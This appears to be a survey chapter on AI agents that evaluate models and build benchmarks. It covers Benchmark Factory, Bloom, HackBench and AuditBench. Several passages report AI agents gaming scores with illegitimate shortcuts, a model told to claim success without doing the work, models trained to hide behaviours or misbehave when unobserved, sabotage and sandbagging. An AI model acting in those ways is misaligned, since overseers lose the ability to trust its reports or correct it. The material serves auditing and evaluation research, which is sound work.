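Agents make similar mistakes in other fields. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave four agents financial data that contained no real effect. Under neutral instructions, the agents reported an effect in 16% to 44% of the samples, compared with 8% for a standard regression test corrected for multiple comparisons. Naming a significance level in the instructions reduced the false findings but also made the agents miss more real effects. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Fisher-R1* that current agents reason unreliably about hypothesis tests, although training on tasks with verified statistical answers helped substantially. For now, it seems safer to have fixed code run the final test than to let the agent decide how to run it.

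### Can a few samples support the same conclusion?

*Evaluation Agent* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers users' questions about image and video generators. A planning agent chooses an aspect to examine, such as whether objects have the requested colours. A second agent chooses a few prompts, the generator produces images or videos, and a tool scores them. The planning agent reads the scores, then either looks at another aspect or writes its answer.

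To check the answers, the researchers compared them with two hand-made benchmarks, VBench for videos and T2I-CompBench for images. They divided the benchmark results into five levels, from very low to very high, and ran the agent ten times for each aspect of each generator. The overall agreement figures come from a follow-up by Tian, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Open Evaluation Agent*:

| | VBench | T2I-CompBench |
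|---|---|---|
| Same level | 44.8% | 53.8% |
| Same or neighbouring level | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| Benchmark's average time per aspect | 77 to 284 minutes | 141 to 386 minutes |
| Agent's time per aspect | 6 to 24 minutes | 5 to 8 minutes |

The agent took at least 90% less time because it used only about 25 samples per question, compared with 290 for VBench and 3,000 for T2I-CompBench. But the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because there are only five levels. An evaluator that always answered "moderate" would be within one level of the benchmark for every generator except those in the top or bottom level. The agent also used the benchmarks' own prompts and scoring tools, which makes agreement easier.

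The agent did worst on aspects where each video either passes or fails. It rated the video generator Latte-1's depiction of human actions at the right level in one of ten runs and missed by more than one level in the other nine. If a generator succeeds 80% of the time, a score based on 25 videos has a standard error of 8 percentage points, which can easily move it to another level. For Latte-1 on four such aspects, using 30 prompts raised the share of answers within one level from 42.5% to 65.0%, but the share at exactly the right level only from 25.0% to 27.5%.

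Conclusions can also depend on which model acts as the evaluator. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed overall agreement only slightly. But when judging whether Latte-1 keeps the main subject consistent throughout a video, GPT-4o was within one level in eight of ten runs, and Claude was in only one.

There is much less evidence that the agent's answers to open-ended questions are correct. The researchers collected 100 such questions from users, but they presented example answers and did not compare the agent's conclusions with people's. In one example, the agent concluded that an image generator handles simple arrangements of objects but may lose details, such as a leaf held in a bird's beak. This is plausible, but confirming it would require testing the generator on many such details in new scenes.

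### Comparison with human annotators

Komoravolu and Mrini (2026), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, did compare an evaluator's findings with people's. Their system looks for weaknesses in a conversational agent. It reads the agent's code, interviews the developer, and searches for research and bug reports about similar agents, then lists the weaknesses it suspects. It tests each one in three conversations, playing a different user each time. A language model marks each conversation, and the next one is harder if the agent did well and easier if it did badly.

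The researchers tried the system on a travel planner and an agent that writes Wikipedia-style articles. Ten professional annotators tested the same two agents. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Suspected weakness | Annotators who reported it | System's score for the agent (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | Losing track of context | 7 | 7.2 |
| Travel planner | Tone | 5 | Not tested |
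| Travel planner | Handling constraints | 5 | 6.3 |
| Travel planner | Contradictory constraints | 0 | 8.9 |
| Article writer | Citations | 8 | 6.0 |
| Article writer | Losing track of context | 4 | 4.3 |
| Article writer | Tone | 3 | Not tested |
| Article writer | Contradictory constraints | 0 | 3.5 |

Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that their system finds more varied and severe failures than the annotators did, but the travel planner results are weak evidence for this. The system tested the planner for five suspected weaknesses that no annotator had reported, and the planner scored above 8 on four of them, so most of the suspicions were wrong. The article writer's score of 3.5 on contradictory constraints is a better candidate for a real discovery.

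The system missed problems with tone in both agents, although half the annotators complained about the travel planner's tone. The system probably never listed tone as a suspected weakness because it is hard to predict from an agent's code.

The scores are also imprecise. If marks for individual conversations had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of three conversations would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a 6.3 and a 7.2 could reflect the same ability. When the researchers removed the code reading and web search, the article writer's score for keeping track of context rose from 4.3 to 8.5, and its score for citations fell from 6.0 to 1.7. They attribute such changes to the missing evidence, but with so few conversations, chance may explain part of them. Running the full system several times would show how much its scores vary when nothing is removed.

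The system finished in 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators took ten days, including scheduling. At that speed, a developer could use it to suggest weaknesses and still have time to test the most important ones properly.

### Do agents know what their experiments will show?

An evaluator that understands a model should be able to predict how the model will do on a new test. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) examined predictions like this for research experiments in general. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers about language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the proposer set a threshold for the result and stated the probability of passing it. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those the proposer considered least worthwhile.

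Kanke scored the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed the threshold, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. An agent that states 80% scores 0.04 if the result passes and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The agents' predictions had an average Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always predicting the pass rate from the other papers. But a new instance of the same model, which saw only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, scored only 0.006 worse than the agents, with a 95% interval that included zero. The proposing agents had also read the code and searched the literature, but this doesn't seem to have improved their predictions.

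An experiment can pass its threshold without supporting the claim it tests. Reviewers judged the evidence inconclusive in 20% of cases where an experiment passed. When a sound experiment missed its threshold, they still judged the evidence informative in 50% of cases, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. Four agents once proposed much the same experiment, and the reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three of the agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and did not. An evaluator should therefore report the size of an effect and its uncertainty, as well as whether it passed the threshold.

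The agents were also not clearly good at choosing among their own experiments. In 38% of cases, their top choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well.

The reviewers and auditors were all language models, and no one compared their judgments with human ones. The findings on the predictions are more reliable, because rerunning the experiment's code determined whether the result passed.

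### Can agents find faults in research?

Kirgis and colleagues compared agents' research with people's by having an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 write papers on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found that some conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agent had rejected hypotheses after testing them on small datasets, some of which it had made up, and presented these weak negative results as real findings. An evaluator would make the same mistake if it concluded from a few failed tasks that a model cannot do something.

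The authors knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems while the agent was working, and they never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agent mostly responded to this useful criticism by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Finding a fault is harder when it is buried in a long record of an agent's work. Li and colleagues at Meta tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 records of AI agents doing machine-learning research. In each record, the agent takes at least one illegitimate shortcut, which raises its score without doing the intended work. The records contain a median of 264 commands, of which only one is part of a shortcut. A model has to read the whole record and identify the offending commands. These were some of the results:

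| Model | Share of flagged commands that were shortcuts | Share of shortcut commands found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3 |

F1 can be lower than both precision and recall because Li and colleagues calculated it for each record and then averaged the results. Even the best model missed, on average, more than a quarter of the shortcut commands in a record. If an automated evaluator misses a shortcut, it may report an ability that the subject model never used.

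The records may not represent real shortcuts well. In 128 of them, a language model inserted the shortcut into honest work. The other 41 contain real shortcuts, but GPT-5.6 Sol found the candidates before people checked them, so any shortcuts it overlooked are missing. Every record also contains a shortcut, so the results don't show how often these models would wrongly accuse an honest agent. Estimating that would require adding records that people had checked and found free of shortcuts.

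## How can conclusions be checked when no hand-made benchmark exists?

Many subjects have no hand-made benchmark. A company that wants to compare coding agents on its private code won't find a public benchmark that covers that code, and writing one may take too long. An evaluator can still check a generated test if it knows what some of the results should be. For example, the test should rank a strong model above a weak one and detect a weakness that somebody has deliberately given to a model.

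### How Benchmark Factory builds a test

*Benchmark Factory*, the Meta system that builds programming tests from a team's past code changes, checks its benchmarks mainly with models of known strength. In each task, the model being tested gets the title and summary of a past change and the code as it stood just before, and has to make the change itself. The researchers built benchmarks for five groups of developers. None of the groups had recorded suitable tests, so GPT-5.5 compared the model's code with the original change and scored it from 0 to 100. The pass mark was between 60 and 80.

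The agent doesn't pick tasks one at a time. It writes a database query that selects them, for example by the size of the change, and works through a loop:

1. It explores the company's records and writes the query, the instructions for the subject models and the other settings. It also sets aside about a fifth of the tasks as a holdout.
2. It runs models of known relative strength on all the tasks.
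3. It separates technical failures from real ones and checks the pass rates.
4. If a check fails, it reads the results to find out why, repairs the benchmark and runs the models again.

The agent can see the holdout results, but it is not allowed to base a repair or an acceptance on them. After five unsuccessful rounds, a person takes over. A person also reviews every benchmark the loop accepts. One round takes about 480 attempts by the subject models.

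### Three checks without an answer key

The checks look only at overall pass rates, so nobody has to label individual tasks:

- **Order:** a clearly stronger model has to pass at least 5 percentage points more tasks than a weaker one. For four of the groups, Claude Opus 4.7 was in the top tier, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were in the middle, and Opus 4.5 was at the bottom. Models in the same tier may finish in either order.
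- **Range:** every pass rate has to lie between 10% and 85%, because a test that is too easy or too hard can't separate the models.
- **Repeatability:** if the models attempt the tasks more than once, the results have to be similar each time.

The researchers didn't repeat the runs when building the five benchmarks, so they didn't use the repeatability check. This matters because a large test can still be noisy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured how much scores jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A set of more than 30,000 questions made with AutoBencher's method was noisier than 300 questions from ARC-Easy, an established benchmark.

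The 5-point margin is a rule of thumb, and a sound benchmark can miss it. If the stronger model's true lead is exactly 5 points, the measured lead will be smaller than that about half the time. The system therefore sends doubtful cases, such as small samples, to a person who can adjust the margin.

### Why the order of repairs matters

An agent that may change anything can always make the results look right, for instance by rewriting the judge's instructions until Opus 4.7 comes first. Benchmark Factory limits this by making the agent try repairs in a fixed order, starting with those that are hardest to tailor to particular models. The agent first rewrites the query, then changes how the tasks are presented, then fixes technical faults. After that it may remove individual defective tasks, but it must turn the reason for each removal into a general rule for selecting tasks. It may change the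 pass mark only as a last resort.

For one group, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 initially passed 70% and 68% of the tasks. The agent rewrote the query to select larger changes, with three to six files and at least 50 lines. This replaced 81 of the 96 tasks used for repairs, and the two models then passed 67% and 59%. The repair is reasonable because larger changes are plausibly harder for any model.

The agent may not change the judge or the expected order of the models, because it could use such changes to pass the checks. People can change either one only if they have outside evidence, such as results from running the code.

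An early failure shows why the pass mark comes last. Opus 4.5 scored 0% because the agent used an invalid model name, so the model never ran. The range check caught the problem, but the agent took the 0% as a sign of low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The loop then accepted the benchmark, and the researchers had to withdraw it. The agent now has to check that each model ran properly before interpreting its score.

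### Do the finished benchmarks rank new models correctly?

After freezing the benchmarks, the researchers drew new tasks and ran models and settings that had played no part in construction, much like the held-out models in *EvalBuilder*. They predicted in advance that GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-5.4 and that Opus 4.7 would do better with high reasoning effort than with low effort. These were the results for the five groups together, on about 550 tasks:

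| Comparison | Pass rates | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | 65.8% and 60.5% | 5.3 points | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Opus 4.7 with high and low effort | 60.6% and 54.4% | 6.2 points | 2.2 to 10.2 |

Nine of the ten comparisons within single groups were in the same direction. The result for reasoning effort is more convincing than the gap between the GPT models, because GPT-5.5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own code. Any bias may be small, since on related benchmarks a Claude judge gave scores about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did but ranked the agents identically. The gap between the GPT models also depends partly on one group, and falls to 3.4 points (p = 0.07) without it.

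Pooling the tasks therefore lets the benchmarks detect fairly small differences between models. It is less clear that the repairs helped, because the researchers compared the models only on finished benchmarks. An unrepaired sample of Meta's code changes might have produced the same ranking.

### Deliberately broken benchmarks

A check is useful only if bad benchmarks fail it. The researchers therefore broke benchmarks in known ways and applied the checks to them:

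| What was wrong | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier | Failed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of one to five lines | 95% | 91% and 93% | 91% | Range, order |
| Code compared with the wrong original change | 0% | 0% and 0% | 0% | Range, order |
| Judge read only the agent's account of its work | 96% | 94% and 96% | 90% | Range |
| Judge didn't see the original change | 100% | 98% and 100% | 90% | Range |
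| Score based only on length | 65% | 54% and 58% | 54% | Order |
| Pass mark of 10 out of 100 | 100% | 98% and 98% | 98% | Range |

The researchers had to run models again on 52 tasks for the five broken judges and pass marks. All six broken versions failed, but so did the real judge. Its average scores put all five pairs of models from different tiers in the right order, but two of the gaps in pass rate were only one task each, well below the 5-point margin. The researchers had therefore set a looser rule before rescoring the results, under which a benchmark fails on order only if it misses the margin and gets at least two of the five pairs wrong by average score. The real judge passes under this rule, and the broken versions still fail.

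The table also shows that a correct ranking is weak evidence that a judge works. The judge that read only the agent's own account put all five pairs in the right order, perhaps because stronger models also write more convincing accounts. Only its high pass rates revealed the problem, and with a pass mark of exactly 94 it would have met the checks. This is a good reason to restrict changes to the pass mark, since an agent that could set it freely might make a judge seem acceptable even if it never looks at the code.

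The researchers also estimated how often a benchmark would pass by luck. They took results from four runs of Opus 4.7 and shuffled them within each task, so that none of the four simulated models was better than the others. In 20,000 simulations, at most 0.22% of random 96-task benchmarks passed on a single attempt, and at most 1.4% passed within five attempts. With a margin of 3 points instead of 5, between 3.3% and 4.9% passed within five attempts. The true risk of a false pass could be higher, because the real agent studies the failures before it chooses a repair, while the simulations drew each new set of tasks at random.

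### What the engineers found

Three engineers reviewed a random sample of 30 tasks, with one engineer per task. They rated 15 tasks good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. They also reviewed 58 of the judge's verdicts and rated 40 of them correct (69%), 13 arguable and 5 wrong (9%). They could see the judge's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with its verdicts.

In all five wrong verdicts, the judge failed code because the model hadn't guessed details of the original change, such as the priority of an item, that the task description had left out. Four of the six poor tasks were also unclear or left out necessary information.

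The checks can't detect this fault if it affects every model equally. Suppose two models would pass 80% and 70% of sound tasks, but a tenth of the tasks have incomplete descriptions that make every model fail. The pass rates fall to 72% and 63%. They are still in the right order, 9 points apart and within the permitted range. People have to read the tasks to find the problem. Their verdicts could also be used to correct the pass rates, as with any judge, but 58 verdicts are too few to do this precisely.

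### Is the expected order circular?

Benchmark Factory bases its expected order of the models on release dates and public results. Those results come largely from earlier benchmarks, so the new benchmarks may repeat the errors of the old ones. If Sonnet 4.6 were better than Opus 4.7 at one team's code, the loop would treat this as a fault and look for other tasks.

Something like this may have happened with one group. The bottom-tier model beat a middle-tier model in two rounds and on the holdout, with a combined p-value of 0.049. Technical problems had limited the benchmark to five projects, and the researchers rejected it. The next version drew on all the group's code and passed without repairs, but by then the researchers had replaced the bottom-tier model, so nobody found out whether the surprising result was real.

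The researchers reply that a valid benchmark must pass the checks, but passing them doesn't prove that a benchmark is valid. They also point to some safeguards. Models of similar strength share a tier. When Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Opus 4.6 under three judges and a check that ran the code, the researchers put both models in the same tier instead of changing the tasks. The checks also apply only to overall pass rates, so a task that a weaker model solves and a stronger one fails can stay in the benchmark. *Benchmark²*, by contrast, counts every such result within a model family against a benchmark.

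This reply is fair, but it means people can't cite a finished benchmark as evidence that Opus 4.7 beats Opus 4.5 on the team's code, because the loop would have rejected any benchmark on which it didn't. They can still use the benchmark for questions whose answers nobody assumed. For example, Opus 4.7 did no better with extra-high effort than with high effort, and the loop didn't select for that result. Strictly speaking, passing isn't always necessary either, since the real judge missed the margin on 52 tasks.

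An expected order can come from something other than earlier benchmarks, such as training time. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese language models, tested benchmarks on checkpoints of one model. The model should generally improve as it trains, so a useful benchmark should give later checkpoints higher scores. Only three of the existing Portuguese benchmarks had both reasonably low noise and a rank correlation above 0.8 between score and training time. The two settings of Opus 4.7 also give an expected order, since more reasoning effort should usually help. But models tend to improve at many things together, so neither method shows which ability a test measures.

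### Submissions with a known verdict

Benchmark Factory also tested its judge on submissions known to be right or wrong, as ExpertCrowd-SWE does with its verifiers. On 142 tasks, the judge passed the original change every time. It never passed a harmless comment, code from another task or padding as long as the original. When submissions contained only the first half of the changed files, the judge passed between 8% and 28% of them, depending on the group. Some of those it passed may have been adequate, but an evaluator should read them before trusting the judge on incomplete work.

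The wrong submissions need to be plausible, because an empty answer exposes only the most obvious faults. For example, a verifier for date tasks that doesn't check the day would reject an empty answer but accept a date with the wrong day. *VerifierBench* (2026) also requires correct answers that differ from the reference solution, to catch verifiers that accept only the reference.

Evaluators can test whether they have enough such submissions by removing one check from the verifier and seeing whether any verdict changes. If none does, the submissions would not reveal that the check is missing. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied this method, known as mutation testing, to the verifiers of well-known benchmarks before using the verifiers' verdicts as a standard. They also required three repeated runs to agree, and resolved unexpected verdicts by hand.

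They then measured how well verifiers written by agents matched those verdicts. With the model GLM-5.2, their system did best, but its kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.79 on a customer-service benchmark and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. The generated verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, as Benchmark Factory's judge did.

Faulty submissions can also show how much a weak verifier would miss. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests whether agents can program the rules of a game, and checks the state of the game throughout play. The researchers created 666 deliberately faulty solutions to 36 tasks. When the verifier checked only the final state, 236 of them (35.4%) passed. Of the 488 submissions from real agents that had failed the full check, 64 also passed. The correct solutions passed both checks, so testing the verifier on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

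### Bloom and models with a planted trait

The same idea works with whole models. Researchers deliberately give a model a trait, then see whether an evaluator can tell the altered model from the ordinary one. They call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the animals biologists study. Most of this work concerns behaviour, where hand-made benchmarks are often scarce.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user. A researcher supplies a description and, optionally, some example conversations. Bloom then works in four stages:

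1. **Understanding:** an agent works out what the behaviour looks like and why it matters.
2. **Ideation:** it invents situations likely to bring the behaviour out, including the user's character and any tools the subject model can use.
3. **Rollout:** it acts out each situation, playing the user and making up the tools' responses.
4. **Judgment:** a judge scores how strongly each conversation shows the behaviour, from 1 to 10, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

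Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. To test it, Gupta and colleagues compared an ordinary Claude model with ten altered versions, each with a different unusual trait. Bloom distinguished the altered version from the ordinary model for nine of the ten traits. For one trait, defending the dignity of inanimate objects, Anthropic reports that the share was near 0% for the ordinary model and about 70% for the altered one.

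The exception was self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Bloom was probably right to find no difference, because the researchers had failed to create one.

Nine out of ten is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers altered the models with hidden instructions rather than training, and they used the same description of the trait that they gave Bloom. A real model's flattery may be subtler or fit the description less well. An earlier agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, separated altered models from ordinary ones in 88% of runs and failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours.

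Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 possible judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75). GPT-5 reached 0.47 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.23. With 40 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.86 is about 0.75 to 0.92. The 0.86 may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the Claude models' mistakes and had chosen conversations from across the whole range of scores.

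A good judge can't make up for conversations that fail to bring out the trait. One altered model was supposed to become more and more cheerful. The average scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points out of 10 when Opus 4.1 played the user, but by only about 1 when GPT-5 did. A low score from Bloom may therefore depend more on the model running the test than on the subject model.

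Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri, its tool for broader audits. It also handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the judge also rates how realistic each conversation is and whether the subject model seems to detect that it is being tested. These ratings help because a model that detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

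### Traits that researchers trained into a model

Training a behaviour into a model makes the test harder. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An investigating agent that wasn't told the behaviour then questioned each model and could make ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. These figures aren't comparable with Bloom's nine out of ten, because Bloom is given the behaviour to test.

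Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the trait. The best tool worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the trait from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. An evaluator that does well on one kind of altered model may therefore do badly on another, or on a model that acquired the trait by accident.

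Some traits appear only in particular circumstances. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models to misbehave only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review the response. Ten standard methods for drawing out hidden behaviour produced the misbehaviour about as often in these models as in control models without the trait. When the researchers then trained a small part of each model on open examples of the misbehaviour, the models with the trait learned it faster than the controls.

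An automated audit can also find the evidence and then leave it out of its summary. In a blind test reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an agent alone flagged only one of three sabotaging models, while a person who read the agent's highest-scoring conversations identified all three.

### How far does this carry over to capabilities?

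The method can also be used for capability tests, but Bloom itself is mostly unsuitable for them. Gupta and colleagues say Bloom is less suitable for checking whether a mathematical solution is right or a program works, because the judge may not be able to tell. A capability test also needs an independent answer key or a verifier.

A weakness can be planted with a simple instruction. Benchmark Factory told Opus 4.8 to leave the code unchanged and claim success. The model's pass rate on a 40-task benchmark fell from 76% to 0%, and the judge pointed out the false claim every time. Benchmark Factory also tested an instruction that should have had little effect on the code, which was to narrate the work in Early Modern English. The pass rate fell from 76% to 66%, but with so few tasks this could easily be chance.

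A model that does no work is easy to catch, so planting a narrow, partial weakness would be a more useful experiment. For example, researchers could tell a model to treat February as having 28 days in some of its calculations, lowering its accuracy on leap-year tasks from 90% to 70%. An evaluator that compared the two versions on 20 separate tasks each would detect the difference only about 37% of the time. With 100 tasks each, it would do so about 95% of the time. Detecting this drop while finding no change in unrelated skills, such as converting time zones, would be direct evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure. A correct ranking of models can't provide that evidence.

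Researchers can plant weaknesses in a model's results instead of in the model itself. *EvalTree* (2025) describes a method for finding groups of related questions on which a model does badly. To test it, researchers chose ten weaknesses, generated artificial results that contained them, and measured how well different methods recovered them. This takes few resources and the right answer is certain, but it tests only the analysis, not whether the evaluator would have written suitable questions or marked the answers correctly.

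Researchers can test whether an evaluator is too quick to conclude that a model lacks an ability by giving it a model with a hidden ability. A password-locked model, described in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), answers correctly when the prompt contains a password and incorrectly when it doesn't. An evaluator without the password is wrong if it reports that the model lacks the ability. However, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that further training may bring out the ability more easily in these models than in models that hide it for their own reasons.

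*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that an altered model should show its trait reliably and otherwise remain about as capable as the original. If training a model to fail at leap years also made it worse at arithmetic, an evaluator could notice a difference without testing leap years.

Planted weaknesses also have a limit that planted behaviours mostly don't, because researchers can easily make a model worse at something but can't instruct it to solve problems beyond its ability. They can therefore check whether an evaluator detects a missing ability, but not whether the evaluator's hardest tasks would correctly measure a model stronger than any that exists.
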